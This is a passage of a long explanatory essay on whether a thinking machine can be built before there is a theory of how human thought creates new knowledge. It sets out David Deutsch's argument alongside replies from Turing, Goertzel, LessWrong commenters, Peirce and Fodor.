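# Can a thinking machine be built before we know how human thought creates new knowledge?

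## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to follow it

In this debate, a thinking machine is one that can create new knowledge in any subject a person can, not only perform tasks it has been set. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a more common term, means much the same thing: a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists disagree about whether anyone can build such a machine before there is a theory of how thought creates new knowledge. The physicist David Deutsch is the best-known advocate of the view that the theory must come first. His opponents point to evolution, which produced human minds without a theory, and to machine-learning systems whose makers cannot fully explain them. Some expect neuroscience to find the mechanism soon, and others think engineers could copy a brain without understanding it.

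Many people on both sides of the dispute accept that a thinking machine is possible, but they disagree about whether we must first understand how human thought creates new knowledge. In the past, some inventions have come before the theory behind them and others after it. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a theory of heat engines. Physicists had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction on paper years before they built a reactor in 1942. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) allowed for the machine to come first. He wanted the word "machine" to cover one that works even though its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they developed it largely by experiment.

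The necessity claim is that we need a theory of how thought creates new knowledge before we can build a thinking machine. We may lack a general theory of how anything creates knowledge, an account of how the human brain does it, or both. Having one would not automatically give us the other.

### Universality of computation

The main reason for thinking the machine possible is the universality of computation, the principle that one general-purpose computer can simulate any physical process, given enough time and memory. The principle grew out of much narrower work in 1936, when Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church each proposed an exact definition of what a person can calculate by rote. According to *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997), a rote method is a finite list of exact instructions that finishes in a finite number of steps and requires no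 equipment beyond pencil and paper, and no insight or ingenuity from the person following it. Turing also described a single machine that could do the work of any other machine that follows such methods. It stores a description of the other machine as a list of instructions, then obeys them. A laptop does much the same whenever it runs a new program.

The 1936 thesis concerns rote calculation, which is very different from having an idea, so it gives little reason by itself to think that a computer could have one. The argument needs a broader claim about physics. Deutsch (1985) made that claim in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, stating that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite system that physics allows. If a brain is such a system, then some program would make a computer do whatever a brain does,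 including what it does when a person thinks of something new.

The principle could be false. Deutsch treated it as empirical, like the conservation of energy. No single experiment can refute it, but a well-tested theory that contradicted it would. Turing's 1936 machine fails the strict version if physics is classical, because classical quantities vary continuously and a machine that moves in discrete steps can only approximate them. Deutsch's remedy was a quantum computer. For brains, approximation may well be enough. Turing compared a digital computer with a differential analyser, which calculates with continuous quantities. The computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print for π, but it could choose among values from 3.12 to 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would struggle to tell the two machines apart.

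In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?* (2024), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson still asks whether a Turing machine can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy, given enough information about its starting state. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks it can't. Aaronson replies that laws of physics that a computer could not simulate would have to look radically different from the ones we believe to be true.

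If the principle holds, it shows that a program for a thinking machine exists, but not how to find it. A universal computer needs a different program for each machine it mimics, and somebody has to find that program. Turing guessed that a billion binary digits of storage would be enough for a machine to pass for a person in typed conversation. There are 2<sup>1,000,000,000</sup> ways to fill a store of that size, a number about 300 million digits long. If his guess was right, at least one of them works, but universality doesn't help us find it.

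It also does not follow that the brain itself runs a program. Meteorologists simulate storms on computers without supposing that storms compute. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2007) argued that the Church–Turing thesis does not support the view that inner computations explain our mental capacities. That view is an empirical hypothesis and needs its own evidence.

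### What "the mechanism is unknown" can mean

People who say the mechanism of thought is unknown may mean quite different things. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) offered a way to separate these meanings. He held that a complete understanding of an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register as his example.

The top level describes what the device computes and why. Marr used the rules of shopping to explain why a cash register should add rather than multiply. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which the goods reach the till should not change the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. These conditions define addition, so the register should add.

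The next level down is the procedure, which covers how the register represents numbers and the steps it takes with them. It might use decimal digits, start from the right and carry whenever a column passes nine. It could also use binary digits, with different steps. The lowest level is the hardware, which could be gears or transistors. The levels constrain one another only loosely. One of Marr's illustrations was a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It played noughts and crosses by the same unbeatable procedure as an ordinary computer program.

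A person can understand a system at one of these levels without understanding it at the others. A technician could trace every wire in the register without realising that it adds, while the shopkeeper knows that it adds but not how it carries digits. For human thought, the hardware question is which cells and connections are active when someone has a new idea. The procedural question is what steps the brain goes through. The top-level question is what a mind has to achieve to create knowledge, and why any procedure should be able to achieve it. A general theory of knowledge creation belongs mainly at the top level, but an account of the human brain needs the lower levels as well.

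Marr's own research shows that the same theory of a task can lead to different procedures for doing it. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio devised two procedures, published in 1976 and 1979, for matching the images from a pair of eyes, both based on the same theory of the task. Experiments on human perception then gave evidence that the brain uses something like the later procedure rather than the 1976 one.

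Marr thought the top level mattered most. He wrote that studying perception through neurons alone was like studying bird flight through feathers and ignoring aerodynamics. He also complained that AI researchers had for too long mistaken a working program for a theory of the task, which implies that a program can work before anyone has the theory. But the vision programs he meant worked in toy worlds of white blocks, some relied on every edge being straight, and their solutions did not carry over to richer scenes. He was also writing about hand-written programs, decades before trained networks took over image recognition.

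### Three strengths of the necessity claim

The necessity claim comes in three strengths, and it is easy to slide from one to another in the course of an argument:

- Nobody can build a thinking machine without understanding how the human brain creates knowledge.
- Nobody can build one without a general theory of how knowledge is created, though the brain's own way of doing it might stay a mystery.
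- Understanding would help. Builders with a theory would get there sooner or with less waste, but builders without one might get there too.

The claim about the brain is the easiest to refute, because a single thinking machine built before neuroscientists understood how the brain creates knowledge would be enough. Refuting the claim about a general theory, which Deutsch defends, would take a thinking machine whose builders had no such theory. The claim that understanding would help is barely a claim of necessity, and few people would deny it, so it is tempting to retreat to it when one of the others is challenged. The rest of the text tests each claim.

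### Four kinds of new knowledge

"New knowledge" also takes several forms, including facts, proofs, methods and explanations. William Herschel's sighting of Uranus in 1781 led to a new fact, that there is a planet beyond Saturn. In the 1990s, Andrew Wiles supplied a new proof, of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had long believed but had not been able to prove. Chemists at Bayer made aspirin in 1897, giving doctors a new method of relieving pain, which they prescribed for some seventy years without knowing why it worked. John Vane provided the explanation in 1971, when he showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, chemicals that promote pain and swelling.

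Vane contributed explanatory knowledge, which is knowledge of why or how something is so, rather than a correct prediction or a working rule. These kinds of knowledge can overlap, since some proofs explain a good deal. The distinction still matters when judging what a machine has produced, because the argument for the necessity claim is mostly about explanations. A machine could produce millions of facts without affecting that argument.

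### How a neural network is trained

Most prominent AI systems today are neural networks, and nobody writes their inner workings by hand. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetical operations that turns input numbers into output numbers. Among the ingredients are multipliers, called weights, which typically start out random. Training means adjusting the weights step by step so that the outputs score better on a chosen measure. It goes roughly like this:

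1. Give the network an example and let it compute an output.
2. Compare the output with the desired one and express the error as a single number.
3. Work out, by calculus, how the error would change if each weight went up slightly.
4. Move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.
5. Repeat with more examples, often many millions of times.

A network with a single weight *w* can show the arithmetic. It multiplies its input by *w*, and its makers want it to triple numbers, but they give it only examples. If *w* starts at 1, an input of 2 produces an output of 2, but the right answer is 6. Measured as the square of the difference, the error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* will reduce the error. With a step size of 0.1, *w* moves to 1 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.6. The output is now 5.2 and the error is 0.64. Another step takes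 *w* to 2.92, and further steps can bring it as close to 3 as needed.

Nobody typed in the 3, but with only one weight, anybody can look at the result and see what the network does. A large language model, a network trained to predict text, has billions of weights. Its makers feed it passages and score it by the probability it gave to the word (strictly, the fragment of a word) that came next. They usually then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

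So the makers choose the layout of the network, the examples, the measure and the rule for changing the weights, but not the procedure that the finished weights carry out. In Marr's terms, they know the bottom level completely, since they can print out any weight. They lack the procedure, and they also lack much of the top level, because the goal "predict the next word" doesn't specify what a system has to compute to do it well. Interpretability research tries to recover the computations after training.

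This machine works even though no one can yet explain how. According to the necessity claim, a thinking machine can't be built before we have that kind of explanation. A defender of the claim can answer that predicting text is different from creating knowledge.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's answer

Doubts about whether a machine can create anything are older than electronic computers. Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer, but never finished it. In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), Ada Lovelace thought the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a suitable form. But she also warned against exaggerating its powers, writing that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform."

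Lovelace thought the engine could work out a formula that nobody had worked out before, so long as somebody knew the series of operations. One of her examples was the Moon's motion. Astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients describing disturbances in it, but fourteen of them differed in sign from one calculation to another, and only 101 of the rest agreed exactly. The engine would have removed the errors of calculation. By her account, then, it could deliver new facts, though it could not anticipate mathematical truths or relations for itself.

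Her remark about orders comes close to the necessity claim. If a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do, and we do not know how people arrive at new explanations, then we cannot order a machine to arrive at one.

Turing's 1950 answers to Lovelace vary in strength. He agreed that the machines of her day gave her no evidence of originality, but said this did not make originality impossible. The Analytical Engine was universal, so if any digital machine can originate something, a large and fast enough engine with the right program could too. This answers her only if some digital machine can originate something. To the complaint that machines never take us by surprise, he replied that they surprised him constantly, often because he had calculated in a hurry. He added that people wrongly assume that once they know a fact, they also know all its consequences. That is true, but an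 unexpected result from a known procedure is the sort of new fact that Lovelace had already allowed. Turing expected his critics to credit the surprise to a creative act of his own, and he did not pursue the point.

Turing's better answer comes later in the paper, where he proposes building a simple machine and educating it as one would a child. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, which makes it strange to insist that the machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Modern training fits that description well, and the answer does show that a machine's abilities need not be limited to what its makers can spell out. But it leaves open whether such teaching could ever produce a new explanation. Turing believed that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but he admitted he had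 "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature".

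## Deutsch's argument that a theory of creativity must come first

David Deutsch made his case in "Creative blocks", an October 2012 essay in the online magazine Aeon. The Guardian ran a shorter version, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) reproduced. His 2019 chapter *Beyond Reward and Punishment* explains why he expects the usual way of training programs to fail for AGI.

Deutsch argues that an AGI must have every human cognitive ability, and that a program with all of them would be a person, with a person's rights. In 2012 he thought the field had made no progress towards this in sixty years, and that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. He blamed bad philosophy. He wrote that the whole problem was a matter of philosophy, "not computer science or neurophysiology", and that an AGI could not be built without philosophical progress.

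Put together, the essay and the chapter give roughly this argument:

1. The laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer to simulate anything a brain does, so some program for an AGI exists.
2. What sets people apart from everything else we know of is that they create new explanations. An AGI would have to do so too.
3. People create explanations by conjecture and criticism. They do not get them by induction, and neither could a machine.
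4. Programmers cannot specify this ability by saying which outputs are correct, because they would need to have the new explanations already.
5. Programmers cannot get there by scoring outputs and improving the score either. There is no fixed standard for a good new idea, and a mind can think without producing any output.
6. They therefore need a theory of how explanations come about, good enough to tell them which programs would create explanations and which would not.
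7. Such a theory belongs to philosophy, and in particular to epistemology, the study of knowledge.

Conclusion: nobody will build an AGI until somebody has made that advance in philosophy.

Deutsch wants a general theory of creativity, not an account of how the human brain works. But he also thinks that all thinking things, biological or artificial, must create explanatory knowledge in fundamentally the same way. If he is right, neuroscientists could learn from the theory what to look for in a brain, but not where to find it.

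### Is there a program to find?

Deutsch still relies heavily on universality. In Joseph Noel Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he argued that universality proves that some program meets the criteria for an AGI. The psychologist Steven Pinker granted that a universal machine could in theory hold a conversation in any language and solve physics problems, but he wanted to return the discussion to practice.

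*Why no AGI?* (2015), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, praises much of Deutsch's essay but raises a different doubt. It argues that many everyday things have no satisfactory physical description. Almost anything can serve as a vehicle, so no list of arrangements of atoms picks out all vehicles, and games are even harder to describe this way. A simulation exact down to the last atom might therefore leave out what makes something a vehicle or a game.

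This barely weakens the claim that a program exists, since a computer could simulate one particular chess match, players included, without anyone defining "game". But it suggests why the program is hard to find. If thinking is like a game in this respect, somebody has to say what thinking is in terms of purposes and meanings, which is very close to what Deutsch is asking philosophers to do.

### Are explanations what sets people apart?

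Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanatory knowledge, so many impressive abilities don't qualify. He wrote that a programmer could easily make a computer pass the mirror test, in which an animal uses a mirror to learn facts about itself. Apes pass the test, but he takes Richard Byrne's research on gorillas to show that apes learn useful behaviours from one another without ever understanding what the behaviours are for.

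People need explanations even to light a fire. Suppose somebody watches an elder cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling to put in it. The learner has to guess what the elder is trying to achieve and what each action contributes. Most first guesses will be wrong, so the learner also needs a way to correct them.

In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch about a cat that has never seen another cat open a door, yet climbs onto a countertop and jumps on the handle. This looks like a guess followed by a test. Deutsch replied that a cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program for coping with unfamiliar surroundings, just as a wolf chasing a rabbit can weave through a pattern of trees it has never seen before. He sees no creativity in this, because another wolf would do the same in the same circumstances. He contrasted it with people telling a scary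 story about a wolf, which no wolf could do even though it takes much less sophisticated programming.

This isn't quite enough, because any deterministic program does the same thing in the same circumstances, and Deutsch himself says that an AGI could be deterministic. He needs to show that the cat's genes already contained the knowledge, but he gives no evidence of that for this cat and this handle. The point matters because if creativity comes in degrees, engineers might approach it gradually, which he denies.

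Deutsch also has a historical reason for distrusting behaviour as a guide. For hundreds of thousands of years, he argues, our ancestors could create explanations but used the ability almost entirely to copy their elders, because their cultures suppressed anything new. An observer could have watched such a group for a lifetime without seeing a single invention. This is speculative, since Deutsch has little direct evidence for how the suppression worked. If it is true, a whole population can have the ability and hardly show it except when children learn to talk.

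### Popper's case against induction

In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume pointed out that no number of past cases guarantees the next one. Most philosophers who accepted this looked for a weaker justification of induction. Karl Popper, the twentieth-century philosopher of science on whom Deutsch relies, concluded instead that scientists do not use induction.

One of Deutsch's reasons was that measurements do not logically imply theories. For two centuries almost every astronomical measurement agreed with Newton's theory of gravity. Nearly all of those measurements also agree with Einstein's theory, which contradicts Newton's, so they cannot have implied either one. Somebody had to think of each theory before measurements could count against it.

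Popper also denied that anyone can begin with observation alone. He once opened a lecture in Vienna by telling the physics students to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. In the passage Deutsch quotes in the essay, Popper ruled out every kind of "instruction by the environment" and replaced it with trial and the elimination of error.

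Deutsch extends this to ordinary learning. In Sana Labs' *David Deutsch*, a 2025 interview, he rejected what Popper called the bucket theory of the mind, the idea that one person pours knowledge into another. He said the listener has to do all the work, using the speaker's words and behaviour as clues to guess what they mean. He added that each of us ends up with a different version of our native language.

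Deutsch uses calendars as an example against induction. He had seen thousands of times, without exception, that the year began with 19. When the year first began with 20, he was not surprised, because he knew how calendars work. He also knew that years would not begin with 19 again for another 17,000 years.

Readers of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, criticized this example in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. One of them agreed that a machine given only the years 1990 to 1999 would predict another year starting with 19, but argued that a machine given every year since 1900 could detect that 0 always follows 9 and that the digit to the left then goes up by one, and so include 2000 among the likely next years. People also have past experience beyond calendars, including what they learned at school. The commenter accused Deutsch of ignoring Solomonoff induction, a mathematical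 scheme that covers every hypothesis a computer could express and gives most weight to simple ones that fit the data.

The criticism of the calendar example is fair, since the example refutes only the crudest sort of induction, but it is less clear that the criticism weakens Popper's position. Another commenter, more sympathetic to Deutsch, answered that all statistical methods rest on assumptions and fail when those assumptions don't hold. Looking at the calendar every second instead of every day would give 86,400 times as much data and would not help. Somebody still has to supply the hypotheses. In Solomonoff's scheme the designer supplies all of them at the outset, and no real computer could work through them. Deutsch makes the same complaint about Bayesian updating, which adjusts the probabilities of ideas somebody has already had.

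Popper's account also leaves a gap. Conscious Entities objected that his followers still have to work out which hypotheses to consider, and there may be infinitely many. A creative process must include conjecture and criticism, but naming them doesn't explain how to come up with a conjecture worth criticising. Deutsch acknowledges this, writing that clearing away the misconceptions "will not, by itself, provide the answer".

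Popper's logic also supports Deutsch's argument less than it first seems to, because a physical process might turn data into good guesses even if nobody can deduce a theory from data. Training removes a neural network's errors step by step, which looks more like Popper's trial and error than like the induction he attacked. Deutsch therefore has to object to where the criticism comes from. A network's makers fix the measure of error before training, whereas people criticise and replace their own standards as they go.

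### Specifying the ability, or testing for it

Most programs begin with a specification. For a program that converts temperatures, you can say exactly which output should go with each input. Deutsch asks what the equivalent would be for a program that explains dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity helps hold galaxies together. If you gave the programmers a list of acceptable explanations, any explanation the program printed from it would not be new, because you would have had to create it yourself to write the list.

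But I can also specify a result with a test instead of a list. For example, I can ask for the factors of a 600-digit number without knowing them, because I can check any proposed factors by multiplying them together.

Proofs work the same way. Software can check a proof written in a formal language line by line, so "find a proof of this theorem" exactly specifies something nobody has yet. Deutsch's point fails for proofs and some methods, but it holds up much better for explanations, because nobody has a mechanical way to check whether an explanation is good.

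One LessWrong commenter thought there was such a check. The commenter suggested that a program could generate hypotheses at random, work out what they imply and compare the results with existing data, which would be inefficient but would work. But with an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 10<sup>148</sup> possible strings of 100 characters. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 10<sup>130</sup> seconds to test them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds old. Fitting the data is also not enough, because a table of every measurement ever made would fit the data perfectly without explaining any of it.

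The commenter answered that creativity is just search, and that experience makes search more efficient. Another reader replied that defining sculpture as a search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms isn't very useful. Deutsch accepts that the quest for understanding is a search in the broadest sense, but says it has no predetermined objective. In his view, every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 came from restricting them more narrowly to moves likely to lead to a win. An AGI could decide in the middle of a game to play for the most interesting position instead, or invent a new game.

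Deutsch concludes that AGI researchers will have to drop the technique of "defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it", even if people do the testing. He imagines a huge online project in which a program improves by talking to human judges, and sees no reason to think that keeping a judge unsure for longer brings it closer to being a person. This is a serious worry, because training depends on small improvements showing up in the score. If a program partway to having a mind scores no better than a good imitator, training may just produce a better imitator. But Deutsch asserts his conclusion without proving it. A score can be a poor guide to creativity and still be good enough for training to make progress, and the only way to find out whether it is good enough is to try.

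The Aeon essay also contains a version of the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment. Suppose somebody temporarily disconnects a living brain from all its inputs and outputs. The brain goes on thinking and creating explanations, so it still has the cognitive attributes of an AGI. Deutsch infers that those attributes cannot consist only of the relationship between inputs and outputs.

Deutsch seems right that thinking can't be defined by outputs, but that is of little use to an engineer. A calculator with a broken display still adds, and its makers can test it by repairing the display. Likewise, someone could reconnect a disconnected brain and ask what it had thought of. Even if two programs with identical outputs might differ in whether they think, outputs could still be good evidence most of the time.

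### From "nobody can specify it" to "nobody can build it"

Even if Deutsch is right about specifications and tests, it does not follow that building an AGI requires a theory. He must also assume that a specification, a test of outputs and a theory are the only ways to arrive at the right program. Evolution used none of them, and copying a brain might not need them either. Deutsch doubts that programmers could imitate evolution, because a computer could not judge whether the evolving programs think unless somebody already knew how to write an AGI. But natural selection produced people without anything judging whether they could think. He also objects that evolving an AGI would cause vast suffering. That is a reason not to try it, but it does not show that the attempt would fail.

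The blogger at Conscious Entities made a similar leap in arguing that no algorithm can recognise things, though trained networks were already recognising cats and faces in 2015 without anyone having written down the rules for either. The blogger reasoned that to apply a rule, you must first recognise the things it applies to. If recognition itself relied on rules, you would have to recognise something else first, and so on in a circle. The blogger concluded that recognition has no rules, and so no algorithm can do it. A commenter on the post suggested how an algorithm still could, if the circle ends in something hardwired that does not need to recognise anything further.

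Deutsch has a reply that the blogger did not have. People train networks to recognise faces using many correctly named photographs, but nobody has a similar collection of future explanations marked right or wrong. The dispute therefore depends on whether a system can acquire creativity while training on something else that people can score, such as predicting text or solving problems with known answers. Deutsch's argument gives reasons to doubt this but does not rule it out. Despite doubts about algorithms, the blogger suspected that the practicalities might come before the high theory.

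In the Aeon essay, Deutsch says the theory should let us identify which algorithms can create explanations without having to run them. In his later chapter, he says that, without running an AGI, nobody can prove from its initial state what it will never think. Part of his interview in *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024) is headed "Proving Something About AGI is Inherently Impossible". These claims are compatible, since knowing that a program can have new ideas is different from knowing which ideas it will have. But he also expects that any testing during construction could do harm, so for most of the project the builders would have to trust a theory they could not test. This is an odd position for a follower of Popper, though the finished program could still refute the theory, because he thinks we will know an AGI when we see one.

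Deutsch's dismissal of neurophysiology is weaker than the rest of his argument. Marr also thought that people should work out what a system does before they study its parts, but that is an argument about where to start. Studying the brain might well still give hints about what creativity is, since the brain is capable of it.

### How small is the missing idea?

Deutsch ends the 2012 essay hopefully, arguing that because humans can create explanations and apes cannot, the information for how to do it must lie in the "relatively tiny" number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He infers that the answer can't be all that difficult and that we may lack only a single idea, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

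He gives no figure for the difference. In 2005, geneticists published the first draft of the chimpanzee genome and found about 35 million single-letter differences from the human genome, a little over 1 per cent of roughly 3 billion letters. They also found about 5 million insertions and deletions, which bring the total to about 4 per cent of the letters. In more complete genomes published in 2025, more than a tenth of the sequence does not line up one to one, and much of that part is repetitive.

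At two bits a letter, the 35 million single-letter differences alone would fill about 9 megabytes. That is small for a modern program but very large for an idea, since the complete works of Shakespeare take up less. Most of the differences probably have no effect on the brain, so the relevant part could be far smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

But the DNA comparison measures only the difference between humans and chimpanzees, not everything intelligence needs. A commenter in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* supposed that intelligence needs four ingredients and chimpanzees already have three of them. The small difference in DNA would then show that the fourth is small, but nothing about the other three, which AI researchers had not built either. Similarly, software companies often send out small updates to very large programs, and an update is useless without the program.

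Deutsch could reply that a thinking machine doesn't need what apes have. He told Patel that animals run programs far more sophisticated than anything a storyteller requires, which suggests he sees creativity as separate. He also guessed that an ape could have a fully human intellect if somebody could change its neurons finely enough to transfer the program from a human mind. Neither remark shows that creativity could work without the perception, memory and learning that humans share with apes.

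Other commenters doubted that the DNA holds all the information. A mother's body might help shape the developing brain, and culture certainly shapes what the brain can do later. One recalled reading that chimpanzees have invented tools, including spears for hunting bush babies, but spread them more by accident than by teaching, so the inventions do not last. Perhaps our ancestors mainly became better at passing things on. Deutsch also thinks human brains evolved for preserving culture, but he holds that passing on complex behaviour already takes creativity.

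Even a very small idea may be hard to find. A 20-character password contains little information, but knowing its length doesn't get anyone into the account. If the information is in the genome, biologists could look for it there, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the problem is purely philosophical.

### Goertzel's reply

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was leading the open-source AGI project OpenCog, answered Deutsch later in 2012 in *The real reasons we don't have AGI yet*. He agreed that AGI was possible and that nobody had built one, but did not think the lack of a philosophical theory explained why. He argued that a painter can make a beautiful picture without a theory of beauty, and saw no reason why the builders of a mind should need a theory of creativity.

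The obstacles Goertzel listed were practical. Computers were still much weaker than brains, and funders put very little money into general intelligence compared with programs for particular jobs. Researchers had also developed many of the components separately, on different principles, and had not got them to work together. He considered integrating them the central problem. He expected general intelligence to emerge when components such as perception, memory and reasoning helped one another closely enough, an interaction he called cognitive synergy.

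He also thought that Deutsch was wrong to set explanation against prediction. Deutsch had written that only a tiny component of thinking is about prediction, but explanation and prediction often go together. Anyone who knows that the seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis can predict that July will be cold in Chile. A system that looks for compact ways to predict many things might find explanations, because they are compact and predict a lot. Deutsch's best answer is that good predictions can come without any explanation. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating cycles without knowing what caused them, and a system built only to predict would have had no reason to look for the cause.

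The painter is a good counterexample to the idea that makers always need a theory, but a painter can see when a picture is going wrong and change it. Deutsch denies that AGI builders can do the same, because recognising a finished mind doesn't help anyone recognise a half-built one. So his underlying disagreement with Goertzel is about whether people can see partial progress towards a mind, and in 2012 neither had much evidence.

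### How the two diagnoses look now

Much of what Goertzel said was missing has since arrived. In Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell put the investment in AI at trillions of dollars, 50 times that of the Manhattan Project. More money and computing power brought abilities that no program had in 2012, so Goertzel was right that they mattered. He looks less right to have emphasized integration, because although companies connect language models to search engines and other tools, the models themselves came mainly from training one kind of network on enormous amounts of text.

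Deutsch's claim that AI progresses by narrowing a program's range of possible thoughts has held up less well. It described chess programs well, but language models can discuss almost any subject, and Russell called their flexibility unprecedented in the history of AI. This flexibility shows that training towards a fixed objective can produce much broader abilities than Deutsch suggested, though it does not show that the models create explanations.

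Deutsch has not changed his mind. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, by Deutsch and Siskin, lists "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI" among the points of a talk Deutsch gave. He told The Spectator Australia that AGI is nowhere near and that existing large language models "are not the way to achieve it". When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a test for a future model, Deutsch replied that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

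If only a finished AGI counts as progress towards AGI, no improvement in AI can count against Deutsch's position until somebody builds an AGI. This makes his position very hard to refute, and Popper distrusted theories that were protected from refutation in this way.

His followers apply the argument to language models more directly. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written with the help of a language model, claims that these systems remix their training text and do not originate explanatory theories. It argues that Darwin did not derive evolution from measurements of beaks, and that if exposure to data could produce creativity, somebody would already have a method for generating Einsteins. But nobody can reliably generate Einsteins by any method, including education, so the lack of one is weak evidence that data cannot produce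 creativity.

The author also says that we cannot program the capacity to create explanations until we understand how humans do it. Deutsch's argument requires only a general theory of creativity, but readers could easily take this claim as a demand for an account of the human mind.

One critic objected that the claim about language models had no supporting evidence, and was willing to bet against the prediction that they will never originate an explanatory theory. The critic added that we have built AI systems that produce language, prove conjectures and handle objects, though we still don't know how humans do any of these. Those examples refute the general rule that we must understand a human ability before we can build a machine that has it, but they don't show that the ability to create explanations can be built this way too. Someone defending the post replied that no language model had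 created an explanatory theory so far, and asked how many years and how much new basic science the critic was allowing for. Those are reasonable questions, but a failure so far would be weak evidence for "never" when the technology is changing this quickly.

Leading researchers disagree about how much is still missing. Russell says that AGI is several major breakthroughs away and that scaling up language models will not produce it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Earlier the same year, he said three to five. If any company builds AGI by then without a theory of how knowledge is created, Deutsch's claim that such a theory is necessary is false. Deutsch could be wrong even if Russell is right, because the missing breakthroughs might be better ways of training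 a network.

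## Where new hypotheses come from, and whether that can be programmed

Popper described what should happen to a conjecture once someone has made it, but he left the question of how people come up with conjectures to psychologists. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought this was partly a question for logic. He worked on it for much of his life and coined the word "abduction" for forming a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. Later writers have argued that computers cannot perform abduction, or at least that nobody knows how to make them do it.

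### Peirce's schema

In 1878 Peirce illustrated three kinds of reasoning with a bag of beans. If you know that all the beans in the bag are white and that a handful came from the bag, you can deduce that the handful is white. If you draw several handfuls and they are all white, you might infer by induction that every bean in the bag is white. If you find some white beans on a table near a bag of white beans, you might guess by abduction that they came from the bag.

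By the time of *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments* (1903), Peirce had given abduction a more general form:

1. Somebody observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be "a matter of course".
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Astronomers reasoned like this when Uranus strayed from its predicted path. The pull of an unknown planet would have made this unsurprising, so they had reason to suspect one, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated where to look for Neptune, proposed an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit. His reasoning had the same form, but there was no such planet. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity that nobody had thought of in 1859.

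Le Verrier's mistake would not have troubled Peirce, who said in his *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) that abduction "commits us to nothing" and only adds a hypothesis to the list of cases to be tried. Scientists then use deduction to work out what else would follow from the hypothesis, and induction to judge it by how those predictions turn out.

A more serious difficulty is that the schema gives no procedure for thinking of A. A already appears in step 2, so somebody must have thought of it before drawing the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this objection to Harry Frankfurt, who made it in 1958, but Peirce had already written that nobody can conjecture A by abduction until its "entire content" is in the premises. He thought the material of a new idea must ultimately come from "the uncontrolled part of the mind", because deliberate reasoning can only hold ideas back.

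Frankfurt considered whether abduction might instead be a filter that picks out the hypotheses worth testing. He rejected this reading because infinitely many hypotheses may account for the same fact, so the filter would let too many through. According to the encyclopedia, however, only a handful might explain the fact satisfactorily. That could answer Frankfurt's objection, but a programmer would still need to know what makes an explanation satisfactory.

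Peirce was more helpful about the time and effort that searching takes. In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (1901), he pointed out that disproving a single hypothesis can take several able people their whole working lives. He thought we might as well give up on many questions unless the human mind has some power to guess right before trying very many hypotheses. He saw evidence of this power in two areas, the behaviour of mechanical forces and how people and some animals think and feel. He advised trying the simplest hypothesis first, partly because it is usually the easiest to reject. In the 1903 lecture he added that a hypothesis you can test in two or three days should come before one that would take a month, even if the quicker one looks much less likely.

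Peirce described a power of guessing right but had no mechanism to explain it. He did identify the practical problem, which is that hypotheses "inundate us", as he put it, and good ones are rare.

### Fodor on relevance

The philosopher Jerry Fodor had spent decades defending the idea that thinking is a kind of computation. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he argued that this idea could not account for abduction.

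Fodor started from the idea that computations are local. They respond to the parts of a symbol and how those parts are arranged, just as you can check the spelling of a word without looking at any other word. Collins (2001) explains this with a vending machine, which responds to a coin's size, shape and density. The machine cannot respond directly to the coin's being worth 50 pence, because that depends on the state and its laws.

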